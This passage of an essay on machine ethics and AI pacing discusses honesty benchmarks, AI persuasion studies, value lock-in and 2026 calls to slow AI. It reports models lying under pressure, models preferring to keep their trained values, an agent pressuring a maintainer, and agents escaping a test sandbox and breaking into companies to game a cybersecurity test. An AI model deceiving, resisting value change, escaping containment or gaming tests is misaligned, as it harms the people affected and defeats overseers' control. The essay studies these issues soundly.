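Part of this may come from the scoring. A small model often has no consistent belief about a fact, and a model without a belief can't lie by this definition, so models that know more have more opportunities to lie. The scorer was also an automated judge, which agreed with human checkers in about 86 per cent of the cases they compared. But neither problem would explain the large differences between highly capable models. Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27 per cent. Ren and colleagues think such differences come mainly from how developers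 design and fine-tune their models.

Resistance to pressure shows a similar split. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested how often misleading pressure persuaded nine models to change a correct answer. More capable models gave in less often on questions of fact (a correlation of −0.78 between capability and giving in), but not on moral questions (0.03). That would be a worrying weakness in a moral adviser, but the models got only about half of the moral questions right even without pressure, no better than guessing. The questions may have been contested or badly chosen, which would make giving in less of a failing.

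These tests quickly become outdated. They also mostly consist of short written exchanges, whereas models can now work as agents that carry out long tasks with real tools and little supervision. An agent needs restraint to stay within the scope its user has authorised, and the fourth guest at the party lacked this restraint.

Machines can become more ethical per decision and still do more damage in total if people give them more work. If a model oversteps its scope once in 10,000 tasks and performs 1,000 tasks a day, it causes one incident every ten days. If its successor oversteps half as often per task, but people trust it with 100,000 tasks a day, it causes five incidents a day. The same arithmetic applies as more people become able to cause a catastrophe.

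### Consensus or progress

In one respect, machine ethics should be easier to speed up than human ethics. A developer can retrain a model much faster than a child can grow up, and can then copy the result. The honesty results suggest that retraining works to some extent, since developers' choices seem to explain why equally capable models differ so much in honesty. Ren and colleagues also made models more honest with fairly simple methods, though the models could still improve a lot.

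But developers have to decide which values to train. Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, argue that both obvious choices are bad. If engineers encode the current moral consensus, machines will keep repeating it. People who might have listened to a reformer will consult a machine instead, and its answers will make their existing behaviour feel justified. Kenward and Sinclair compare this to "frozen accidents" in English employment law, where rules made for masters and servants survived long after the relationship had changed because later laws built on them.

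If engineers instead encode more progressive values, a small group will have chosen everyone's morality without democratic authority. Kenward and Sinclair also expected people to reject such machines, because people tend to resent anyone who seems to claim the moral high ground and to discount the opinions of outsiders, and a machine is more of an outsider than any person.

They define moral progress cautiously to avoid assuming the answer. A change in values counts as progress if it makes people behave in ways that substantially reduce the risk of catastrophic suffering without a corresponding increase in human rights violations. They allow that other changes may count too. Many moralities would pass this test, so an engineer couldn't use it to choose among them.

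Evidence since 2021 shows that people accept moral advice from machines quite readily, so they may reject progressive machines less often than Kenward and Sinclair feared. But this also increases the danger of freezing the consensus, since machines can only do that if people listen to them. The evidence doesn't resolve the question of legitimacy.

Anthropic tried to find a way between the two in *Claude's Constitution*, which it published in January 2026 to describe the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. It wants the models to treat ethics as an open subject of inquiry, and does not commit them to one ethical theory. It hopes their ethical understanding will grow, perhaps beyond that of the people who made them, so that they can help people understand ethics better. But it wants them to keep a strong preference for acting in conventional ways. A model should suspect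 any reasoning that leads it to a conclusion badly at odds with values most people share. For now, Anthropic also gives very high priority to the models not undermining human oversight.

A model that followed this would be free to argue for an unpopular moral view but not to impose it. That seems sensible while nobody can reliably check a model's values. The drawback is that if the model is right and people are wrong, nothing improves until people are persuaded. A more immediate difficulty is that a constitution describes how a company wants its models to behave, and only tests of their conduct can show whether they do.

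### Learning the direction of change

Tianyi Alex Qiu and colleagues, who later proposed the lock-in hypothesis, suggested that machines could learn from how morality has changed. For *ProgressGym* (2024), they collected historical texts from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century and trained 18 language models on them, with separate models for each century. Developers can use these models to test whether a training method keeps up with changing values, predicts the next change, or avoids the loop in which people and models reinforce each other's beliefs.

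One of the methods they tried extrapolates values by estimating the direction in which they have been moving and projecting it forward. This would avoid freezing the present consensus, but trends in moral opinion can be poor guides. Extending the rise in American support for same-sex marriage between 2009 and 2015 would have given a figure of about 97 per cent by 2026, when actual support was 65 per cent. Extending the trend in Virginia slaveholders' opinions from the 1780s to the 1830s would have predicted even more enthusiasm for slavery. A machine can learn from history how values changed, but deciding which changes were progress takes moral judgement.

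A more ambitious idea is to have AI agents research how to make AI systems behave as people intend. These agents are called automated alignment researchers, and are the subject of August 2026 work by Chen Yueh-Han and others. Many copies could work at once, so research might go much faster wherever results can be scored reliably.

Ethics is hard to score reliably, and testing many changes quickly makes unreliable scores more misleading. Suppose a model lies in 40 per cent of cases, and an automated researcher tries 1,000 changes to its training, none of which has any effect. If it tests each version on a fresh set of 1,000 questions, chance alone will make the results vary by about 1.5 percentage points either way. The best of the thousand will typically seem to lie in only about 35 per cent of cases, and the researcher will report a success. Retesting that version on new questions would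 expose the error, and MASK holds back 500 questions partly for such reasons. A flaw in the scoring itself is harder to correct for, because it will also affect the retest.

### Machines that revise their own values

In all these approaches, people change the machine's values from outside, or at least decide how the machine may change them. That is closer to moral bioenhancement than to growing up. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, says that an AI system would have its own ethics only if it could work out moral principles for itself, act on them because they are its own, and revise them when it finds that they conflict. He does not count a model that changes its behaviour because training rewarded the change. This standard may be too strict, since praise and punishment also shape children's morals, but children can later question what they were taught.

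Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, take a similar requirement from the political philosopher John Rawls. For Rawls, a person has two moral powers. One is a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, a view of what is worth wanting in life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a machine could have both powers without being able to feel anything.

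Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think current systems have Rawls's two moral powers, or that greater capability will produce them automatically. One obstacle is that Rawls attributed these powers to people over a complete life, while a model that runs for a few minutes has no time to live by a set of values, find faults in them and change them. A chatbot may concede a moral point in one conversation and have no record of it in the next. They expect developers would have to build the powers deliberately, through choices about design and training, and want companies and governments to decide openly whether to do so.

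Developers have reason to hesitate before letting a machine revise its own values. It might correct a mistake they had trained into it, but it might also abandon something they had got right. If it also preferred to keep its new values, as the more capable models in Mazeika's study preferred to keep their old ones, developers could find it hard to change them back.

Lu thinks people might eventually learn from such a machine, and he compares it to AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Professional players studied its strange new moves and adopted some of them. They could tell the moves were good because AlphaGo kept winning, but someone who hears a strange new moral argument from a machine has no such results to check it against.

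## From 2024: whether capable agents impose or influence with respect

An agent that can't convince others of a strange new moral argument can keep arguing or use its power to get its way. The more capable it is, the less it needs to argue. This is why people worry that an agent whose capability grows faster than its moral maturity will impose its views on those weaker than itself. They used to worry mainly about empires and governments, but now they also worry about AI systems and the companies that build them.

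### Mill's exception and Lewis's conditioners

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) defends leaving people alone unless they harm others, but Mill made an exception for children and for whole peoples he considered immature. In a passage that Walford reproduces in *On Liberty, Despotism and Suppression*, Mill called despotism "a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", provided that it aims to improve them and does so. He thought the principle of liberty did not apply until people could improve through free and equal discussion.

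Mill had a professional interest in the subject, having worked for thirty-five years, until 1858, for the East India Company, which governed much of India. In *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, he claimed that "barbarians have no rights as a nation", except a right to treatment that would fit them to become one as soon as possible. He added that the ordinary rules of morality between individuals still applied.

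The ruler himself judges whether he has met the exception's conditions. He decides that his subjects are immature, that he is improving them and that they are not ready yet. The obvious way for a people to show that they can govern themselves by discussion is to do it, and a despot prevents that. A machine that thought humanity immature could use Mill's exception almost word for word. Anyone who accepts the gap claim already grants that humanity is immature, so they need to explain why a more mature agent shouldn't take over.

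The literary scholar C. S. Lewis was more worried about the people doing the improving. In *The Abolition of Man*, a short book based on lectures he gave in February 1943, he argued that humanity's power over nature is really "a power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument". Those who control aeroplanes and radio can share or withhold the benefits, and can also drop bombs and broadcast propaganda. Contraception gives the living power over the unborn, especially if they use it for selective breeding. Lewis imagined a time when people finally master human nature, and a few hundred "conditioners" choose the values of everyone who comes after them.

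Teachers have always tried to shape children. Lewis thought that good teachers passed on a morality they also had to obey, as grown birds teach young birds to fly. The conditioners would be more like poultry-keepers, who make birds "thus or thus" for purposes the birds know nothing about. They would no longer feel bound by any morality, and would decide what conscience other people should have. Lewis believed in an objective morality that all cultures roughly share, and thought that without it any rule over others was tyranny.

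Lewis's claim about technology is too sweeping. A vaccine gives its maker some power over the people who need it, but those people gain much more than they lose. He was right, though, that a new power goes to particular people first, as the cotton gin went to the planters.

### Steering the future without tyranny

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took up Lewis's worry in 2024 in ten essays called *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Carlsmith worried that AI systems might impose on people, but also that people trying to prevent this might become tyrants over AI systems and later generations.

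Much of the series responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI who also uses the paperclip machine as his standard example. As Carlsmith describes him, Yudkowsky trusts neither nature nor intelligence by itself, so he wants agents with good values to steer the future. Carlsmith points out that this distrust tends to extend to other people. If slightly wrong values lead to disaster once a powerful agent acts on them, most humans can't safely steer the future either, and someone who applies this view consistently may end up trusting only himself.

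Carlsmith resists this by separating two complaints about the paperclip machine. It would kill people and take their property, and it would fill the future with worthless objects. He imagines a group of kind, law-abiding humans whose only odd trait is spending their money on making paperclips. Their neighbours have no more right to stop them than to stop stamp collectors. He then supposes that these people work harder than everyone else and come to control most of the future's resources entirely through fair dealing. Carlsmith thinks turning nearly all of those resources into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste, but wouldn't justify the kind of violence that people may use against an invader. A society that treats a difference in values as grounds for force will have either constant conflict or only one set of values.

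Carlsmith asks what makes a boundary between agents hold, and says that in Yudkowsky's world there are only two answers, "hard power, and ethics". This is probably the clearest statement of the worry about imposition. Weak agents often respect boundaries because their neighbours can retaliate. If one agent becomes much stronger than the rest, only its ethics protect them. This can be dangerous even if the agent's ethics haven't changed, because they may never have been good enough to restrain it on their own.

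One remedy is to keep hard power widely spread. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *the technology of liberalism* argues that kindness between groups depends on many people being able to attack, and that democracy became possible once a peasant could easily learn to shoot a knight. That may be true of muskets, but spreading the ability to attack with engineered viruses would protect everyone from a tyrant while increasing the number of people who could cause a catastrophe.

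Carlsmith replies to Lewis that shaping later people's values doesn't always make them less free. In his example, you can create either Alice, who will care only about paperclips, or Bob, who will love joy and be glad to exist. You choose Bob, knowing how he will behave. He can still think for as long as he likes and act on his own reasons, and you haven't overridden anyone's wishes. Breaking into Alice's house and rewiring her brain to make her more like Bob would be different, because she already exists and objects to it.

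This distinction is less helpful than it first seems. A dictator could fill the future with happy, loyal copies of himself without rewiring anyone. A small child has no settled values for her parents to consult, so they have to shape her to some extent. AI developers are in a still more awkward position, because they adjust the same network over and over rather than creating a finished Bob in one step. If the network acquires values of its own along the way, further training may be more like what happens to Alice. Whether that wrongs the network depends on whether it has interests that matter morally, which nobody knows.

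Carlsmith argues that refusing to steer at all wouldn't solve the problem, because the future would then depend on other people's choices and on blind processes like the one that produced smallpox. But his principles only describe how a powerful agent should behave. A reader who admired the series replied that dealing with dangerous AI through niceness would be lovely, but that nobody has a viable plan for it.

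### Does power make people worse?

The danger would be greater if power also weakened people's ethics, as Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed in 2003. Reviewing earlier research, they argued that people with power pay more attention to rewards and act with less inhibition, while people without it watch for threats and hold back. They described an unpublished experiment in which students were put in groups of three and one was randomly chosen to judge the other two. When a plate of biscuits arrived, the judges were more likely to take a second one and ate more messily.

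Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006) tested whether power makes people worse at seeing things from another's point of view. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, they asked some students to write about a time when they had power over someone, and others about a time when someone had power over them. Each student then drew a capital E on their own forehead. About a third of those who had recalled having power drew it so it looked right to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them, compared with about one in eight of the others. In further experiments, people who felt powerful were more likely to forget that others didn't have the same information, and made more mistakes in reading emotions from faces.

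Later attempts have not replicated the forehead result. The open-science group FORRT, which keeps a record of replications, lists one failed attempt under *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*. It was part of Many Labs 3, a 2016 project that repeated ten known effects with about 2,700 students at 20 sites and several hundred people online. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, then tried again in person and online and reported an odds ratio of 0.85 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.33), where 1 means no effect. Galinsky's percentages correspond to an odds ratio of about 3.6, far outside that interval.

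The method may be weak. Other psychologists had reported that feeling powerful improves people's golf, but Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, concluded that the feeling may have little or no effect. Writing about power for a few minutes is also very different from governing a province for ten years.

Experiments that give people real control are more relevant. In 2015, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let some participants decide how to divide money between themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers and more options more often enriched themselves at the group's expense. Character also seems to matter. In 2012, Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reported that power made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to their self-image, and less selfish if it mattered a lot. That would fit the worry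 about immature agents well, but part of the evidence came from another small experiment that asked people to write about power, so the finding needs a large replication.

### Persuasion that people cannot check

An agent that can persuade almost anyone may not need force. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI that was trying to change their mind.

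The human debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuader | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
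| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The shifts are relative to a chat about an unrelated topic. The last row compares the debaters with AI in the same experiment, where AI led by 6.0 points before coaching. During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations, but their improvement was too small to rule out chance. None of the 275 people who tried to persuade others in the first two experiments clearly beat the AI's average.

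The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12.

Giving someone facts and arguments is normally respectful, because she can examine them. But someone who talked to the unrestricted AI received roughly 1,900 words over six or seven exchanges. At 240 words a minute, that is about eight minutes of reading, with a new factual claim every thirteen seconds, so she could check hardly any of the claims. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made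 things up. If falsehoods work about as well as truths, the technique doesn't depend on the listener's judgement the way reasons should.

Some evidence points the other way. People usually lose opinions more quickly if they adopted them without much thought, but the opinions the AI produced did not fade faster than those human persuaders produced. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Only the AI's effect was still detectable.

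In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, though neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The researchers had told the AI to explain what donations achieve, which is a good reason to give if the claims are true. But participants also rated the AI higher than the canvassers on techniques such as moving from small commitments to larger ones, which works mostly because people want to seem consistent. These ratings are only impressions, and someone who has just decided to donate may rate everything highly.

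Participants had consented and could leave after two exchanges, but nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Telling them might not have protected them, since people who know that advice comes from an AI tend to follow it anyway. People still have reason to want to know, because the company behind a model can decide which positions the model will argue for. Even if everyone had access to the same model, that company would have the kind of power Lewis described.

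Persuasion can also turn into pressure. In an August 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent pressured a real software maintainer.

### Four checks and a village well

Carlsmith thinks the ethics of influencing someone depends on how the influence works and on whether the person consents, understands what they are getting into and can decline. People can check an AI mentor's methods against these criteria, and also check whether the result can be undone, even when they can't judge the mentor's conclusions.

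Suppose a foundation worth $2 billion wants to help a village of 200 families. The women walk two hours a day to fetch pond water that often makes their children ill. A well would cost $40,000. The foundation also wants the village's girls to stay in school instead of marrying at fifteen.

| Check | Question | What the foundation should do |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Do the villagers know who is influencing them and why? | Say from the start that it also cares about schooling |
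| Reasons | Can they examine the case for the well? | Share its water tests, and pay for an adviser they choose |
| Refusal | Can they say no without losing anything they already have? | Continue its other help whatever they answer |
| Reversibility | Can they change their minds later? | Keep the path to the pond open, and train local people to repair the pump |

The foundation could withhold the well until the village sends its girls to school. The villagers could still refuse, but their children would go on drinking from the pond, so the foundation would be using their need for the well to get their agreement on a different question.

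Sarah Baird, Craig McIntosh and Berk Özler tested such conditions in Malawi in 2008 and 2009 by giving monthly payments to teenage girls and their families. Some received the money only if the girl attended school, and others received it regardless. The unconditional payments reduced dropping out less than half as much as the conditional ones. But marriage and pregnancy were less common among girls whose payments were unconditional, because those who left school still had the money. The condition gave the donors more of the schooling they wanted but cut off payments to the girls most at risk of early marriage. The foundation would do better to provide the well without conditions, then offer school places separately and argue for them.

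Good intentions and willing recipients aren't enough either. From the 1970s, UNICEF and other agencies helped families in Bangladesh switch from dirty surface water to millions of shallow wells. Nobody routinely tested the water for arsenic, and officials first confirmed the contamination in 1993. In 2000, Allan Smith and colleagues estimated that between 35 and 77 million people were at risk of drinking contaminated water. Workers later painted unsafe wells red and safe ones green, which let many families use a neighbour's safe pump, but this could not undo years of poisoning. An honest adviser would therefore also tell the villagers what nobody has tested.

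If the village headman turns down the school places, the girls may still want them, so the foundation could offer places directly to the girls and their mothers. It shouldn't take girls away from their families, though. Carlsmith similarly argues that private homes deserve protection from meddling neighbours, but that this protection doesn't give parents a right to abuse their children.

Even if the foundation does all this, the villagers still depend on its goodwill. *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025) raises this problem for personalised AI advisers. It gives priority to non-domination, the principle that nobody should live at the mercy of another's unchecked power, and calls for the public to be able to contest the norms that advisers apply. The villagers would be safer with a legally enforceable contract or a second donor to turn to. The foundation's moral growth cannot replace these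 protections, because they are meant to work when the foundation behaves badly.

### When restraint is neglect

A foundation that keeps its money and never visits the village also passes all four checks. It has deceived nobody and forced nothing on anyone, but the children keep drinking from the pond. The well would cost it 0.002 per cent of its wealth, so leaving them alone looks more like neglect than respect. Carlsmith's idea of being nice includes helping others on their own terms when that requires little of the helper.

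Restraint can do far more harm than that. In April 1994, two weeks into the genocide in Rwanda, the United Nations Security Council voted to reduce its force there from about 2,500 peacekeepers to 270. The killers murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days. Stronger intervention would have imposed on the killers to protect their victims, who had not asked the peacekeepers to leave, whereas Mill's despot overrules people for their own improvement. The checks therefore have to cover everyone affected, including those whom inaction would harm.

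Capability can also make force less necessary. Carlsmith imagines seeing a Nazi about to kill five children. Most people think it permissible to shoot him. If you had no bullets, only a dart with a drug that would permanently make him kind, Carlsmith thinks you could use it, even though rewriting someone's values against their will is normally among the worst things you can do to them. A still more capable rescuer could jam the Nazi's gun and leave both his life and his mind alone. Having that option makes both the bullet and the dart harder to justify.

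Wealth has a similar effect. Suppose an agent wants a farmer's field and could seize it at a cost of 10 or buy it for 50. An agent with only 20 has to seize the field or give up. An agent with 10,000 can buy it, and the extra 40 is only 0.4 per cent of its wealth, so it needs to care only slightly about the farmer to choose buying over seizing. Some people therefore hope that a very powerful AI system would spare humanity even if it cared about us only a little.

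But the system might not care at all. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* objects that people who hope for such niceness overestimate how kind even humans are, since humans have often shown no kindness to animals or to people outside their own group. A more capable agent gives up less by respecting others, but it still has to be willing to give that up.

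Respectful persuasion is sometimes measurably less effective. Suppose a mother is unsure about vaccinating her son against measles, and an AI adviser has good evidence that she should. Saying nothing would be neglect, because the boy bears the risk. The adviser could give her a few facts at a time, with sources, and let her think. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, limiting the AI to human length and speed made it 4.2 points less persuasive, so a few more parents might decide against the vaccine. But if the adviser overwhelms her with dozens of claims, she will probably be about as likely to agree even if many of them are false.

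## Proposals to change the order or the pace, 1980 to 2026

Careful advisers, enforceable contracts and laws that restrain powerful companies all take time to build, and powerful agents may arrive first. People could respond by slowing the development of capabilities, speeding up moral growth or changing the order in which inventions appear. Changing the order is the least demanding option, because nobody has to give up an invention for good.

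### Defences before weapons

Nick Bostrom argued for differential technological development in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. This means delaying dangerous technologies and hastening beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, that meant working on vaccines, sensors and protective gear while putting off anything that would help make weapons. The order matters because a dangerous technology is very hard to take back once many people have it.

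Suppose a new weapon will be ready in ten years and the defence against it in fifteen, with a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe in each year when only the weapon exists. The total risk over the five unprotected years is 14 per cent. If governments delay the weapon by two years and bring the defence forward by two, the world still gets both inventions, but only one unprotected year remains and the risk falls to 3 per cent.

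Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues (2022) described three kinds of technology worth developing early. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology less dangerous, as automatic shutdown does for a reactor. Defensive technologies protect people from it, as air filters do when they remove an engineered virus. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less danger, as solar panels do when they replace coal.

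In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei took a similar view of AI. He thought people could not stop its progress but could change the order in which they built things: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He wanted researchers to understand what happens inside AI models before the models became too powerful.

It can be hard to tell protective research from dangerous research, since knowing how a virus enters a cell helps people design both vaccines and weapons. The correlations in *Safetywashing* suggest a partial test for AI. If a method improves safety scores only by making models more capable, it has not changed the order in which safety and capabilities develop.

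In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the idea from technology to knowledge, calling for differential intellectual progress, which gives priority to intellectual work that reduces risk. The essayist Brian Tomasik used this idea to argue for advancing philosophy, social science and international cooperation ahead of faster computers. His proposal is close to putting moral maturation first. But moral and technical progress are hard to separate, because a country with better schools and more trustworthy courts usually also trains better engineers and attracts more investment.

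### What people learn only by using a technology

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, had already described a more basic obstacle in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change a technology but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

This can defeat even a sensible attempt to put safety first. Early refrigerators used poisonous gases, and leaks sometimes killed whole families. In 1928 chemists working for General Motors found a substitute, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were neither flammable nor poisonous in ordinary use. Nobody could reasonably have foreseen then that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of this in 1974, and governments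 agreed in 1987 to cut production.

Moral learning can also depend on using a technology. Before the first birth from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in 1978, critics feared for the children's health and for how parents would regard a child conceived in a laboratory. More reflection could have sharpened these worries but not settled them. Doctors have since used IVF to help conceive more than ten million children, and most of those fears have faded. Objections to destroying embryos remain because they never depended on how the children turned out.

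Collingridge concluded that people should prefer decisions they can correct, where mistakes show up quickly and are easy to fix. For example, a company can withdraw an AI model that runs only on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Even so, people can learn from using a technology only if they survive the first mistake.

### When speed helps

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks, which last as long as the world stays in a certain condition, from step risks, which come with a particular change. Asteroid strikes are a state risk for a civilisation that can't deflect them, while switching on a new kind of machine is a step risk.

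Suppose humanity is in a dangerous stage with a state risk of 0.1 per cent a year, and has to take ten risky steps to get out of it. Humanity can take these steps over a century, with a 1 per cent risk at each, or over fifty years, with a 2 per cent risk at each.

| Source of risk | A careful century | Fifty hasty years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% for every year | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| Ten steps, at 1% or 2% each | 9.6% | 18.3% |
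| Both together | 18.2% | 22.3% |

Considered alone, the first row is a reason to hurry and the second is a reason to slow down. With these invented numbers, haste is worse overall, but it would be better if it raised the risk of each step to less than about 1.5 per cent. People with the same values can therefore disagree about pace because they disagree about the numbers.

The careful century is safer only because people use the extra time to reduce the risk of each step. If every step carried a 2 per cent risk no matter how long people prepared, waiting would only add state risk.

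### Growth that pays for safety

Economic growth might reduce danger without anyone becoming a better person. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued this in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), which he later revised with the economist Philip Trammell. In a simple form of their model, the risk of catastrophe in a given year is

δ = *k* × *A*ᵅ × *x*ᵝ

where *A* is the level of technology, *x* is the share of potential output that people consume, and *k* is a constant. People give up the rest for safety, whether by paying for inspectors or by leaving dangerous machines unbuilt. The exponent α measures how quickly technology adds danger, and β measures how well sacrifice reduces it.

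Aschenbrenner and Trammell assume that β is larger than α, so a society that improves its technology without consuming more becomes safer. They also assume that extra consumption loses value fairly quickly as people get richer, while they still want to stay alive. A poor society therefore consumes everything it can, and its risk rises with its technology, whereas a rich society has less use for another car and gives up more for safety.

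Let α be 1 and β be 2, and suppose that when a person's consumption doubles, an extra pound is worth a quarter as much to them. The table shows what happens when technology improves eightfold, if the value people put on survival stays the same.

| | At first | Later, if policy follows people's wishes | Later, if policy doesn't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output consumed | 80% | 20% | 80% |
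| Consumption (100 at first) | 100 | 200 | 800 |
| Risk per year | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.8% |

In the middle column, people are twice as rich and half as likely to die in a catastrophe. The yearly risk first rises and then falls as technology improves. If technology keeps growing exponentially, the risk falls fast enough to leave a chance of surviving indefinitely. Faster growth usually reduces the total risk, because society spends less time at each dangerous level and becomes willing to pay for safety sooner.

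The last column shows what happens if people's willingness to pay does not become policy, which is easy to imagine because safety is a shared good. If a precaution costs a company $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to the world, but only $5 billion of that benefit goes to the company, it won't take the precaution unless someone forces it to. Governments have the same problem with each other. Delay also moves a society towards the last column, and the accident laws that Ogburn studied took about half a century to catch up.

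Aschenbrenner and Trammell also recognise that their conclusion can fail if acceleration itself adds enough step risk. They still give the best reason to doubt that moral maturation is necessary, because in their model ordinary self-interest is enough as long as institutions act on it.

### Calls to slow AI, July to September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" around its new capabilities.

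On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the next day. They wanted the United States to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). These tools would be used to slow development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories said society might need extra time "to address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

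The prisoner's dilemma in Axios' headline explains why they involved a government. In a simple example, two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing. Each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and gain 1 instead of 3. They can avoid this if each can check that the other is slowing down and start racing again if it isn't.

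In January, Dario Amodei argued that substantially slowing AI was untenable. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. By September he had changed his mind about slowing down, though not about stopping. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. First, AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the Hugging Face attack had done little damage only because the agents weren't more capable. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

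He proposed three steps. First, companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. Second, companies and governments in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace. Third, democracies would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Permanent evaluators would provide the checking companies need to escape the prisoner's dilemma.

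Amodei also explained why he had not supported calls for a pause in 2023. He thought nobody would have known what to do with the time, because studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". This is Collingridge's dilemma applied to safety research, which had to wait until there was something worth studying. But he now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his proposed uses for that time, including aligning models with human values, understanding how they work inside, and testing them for longer.

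Rival companies were unusually supportive. Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that OpenAI had begun writing a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe, before training runs likely to make a model much more capable. Altman said that pacing meant going more slowly than OpenAI could, but not stopping.

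### Objections to a slowdown

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for regulation in return. He argued that they were setting the pace themselves, according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. He thought they already had a selfish reason to be careful, since they would face enormous product-liability claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, pointed out that Europe had already chosen liability, with strict rules due to start on 9 December.

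Liability works well for harms that a company can pay for, much as compensation laws made factory owners prevent accidents. It works less well for larger harms, and it cannot work if a disaster is bad enough to leave no court to sue in. For example, a company worth $1 trillion that runs a 1 per cent risk of a $10 trillion disaster imposes an expected loss of $100 billion on the world, but its own expected loss is at most $10 billion.

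The other main objection concerned China. Sacks thought China was unlikely to join any agreement, and said that if Americans paused all development, "they will race ahead", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. Trump also rejected a slowdown. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China, which made his plan less welcome there.

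Forethought argued in October that the United States could slow down and stay ahead of China, because its real advantage was having about nine times as much computing power for AI. If so, Sacks's fear is exaggerated, since a pause of a few months would erase a lead of the same length but not a lead in computing power.

Others doubted the companies' motives. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that the investor Michael Burry called the proposal self-serving because slowing development helps whoever is ahead. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, though this doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong.

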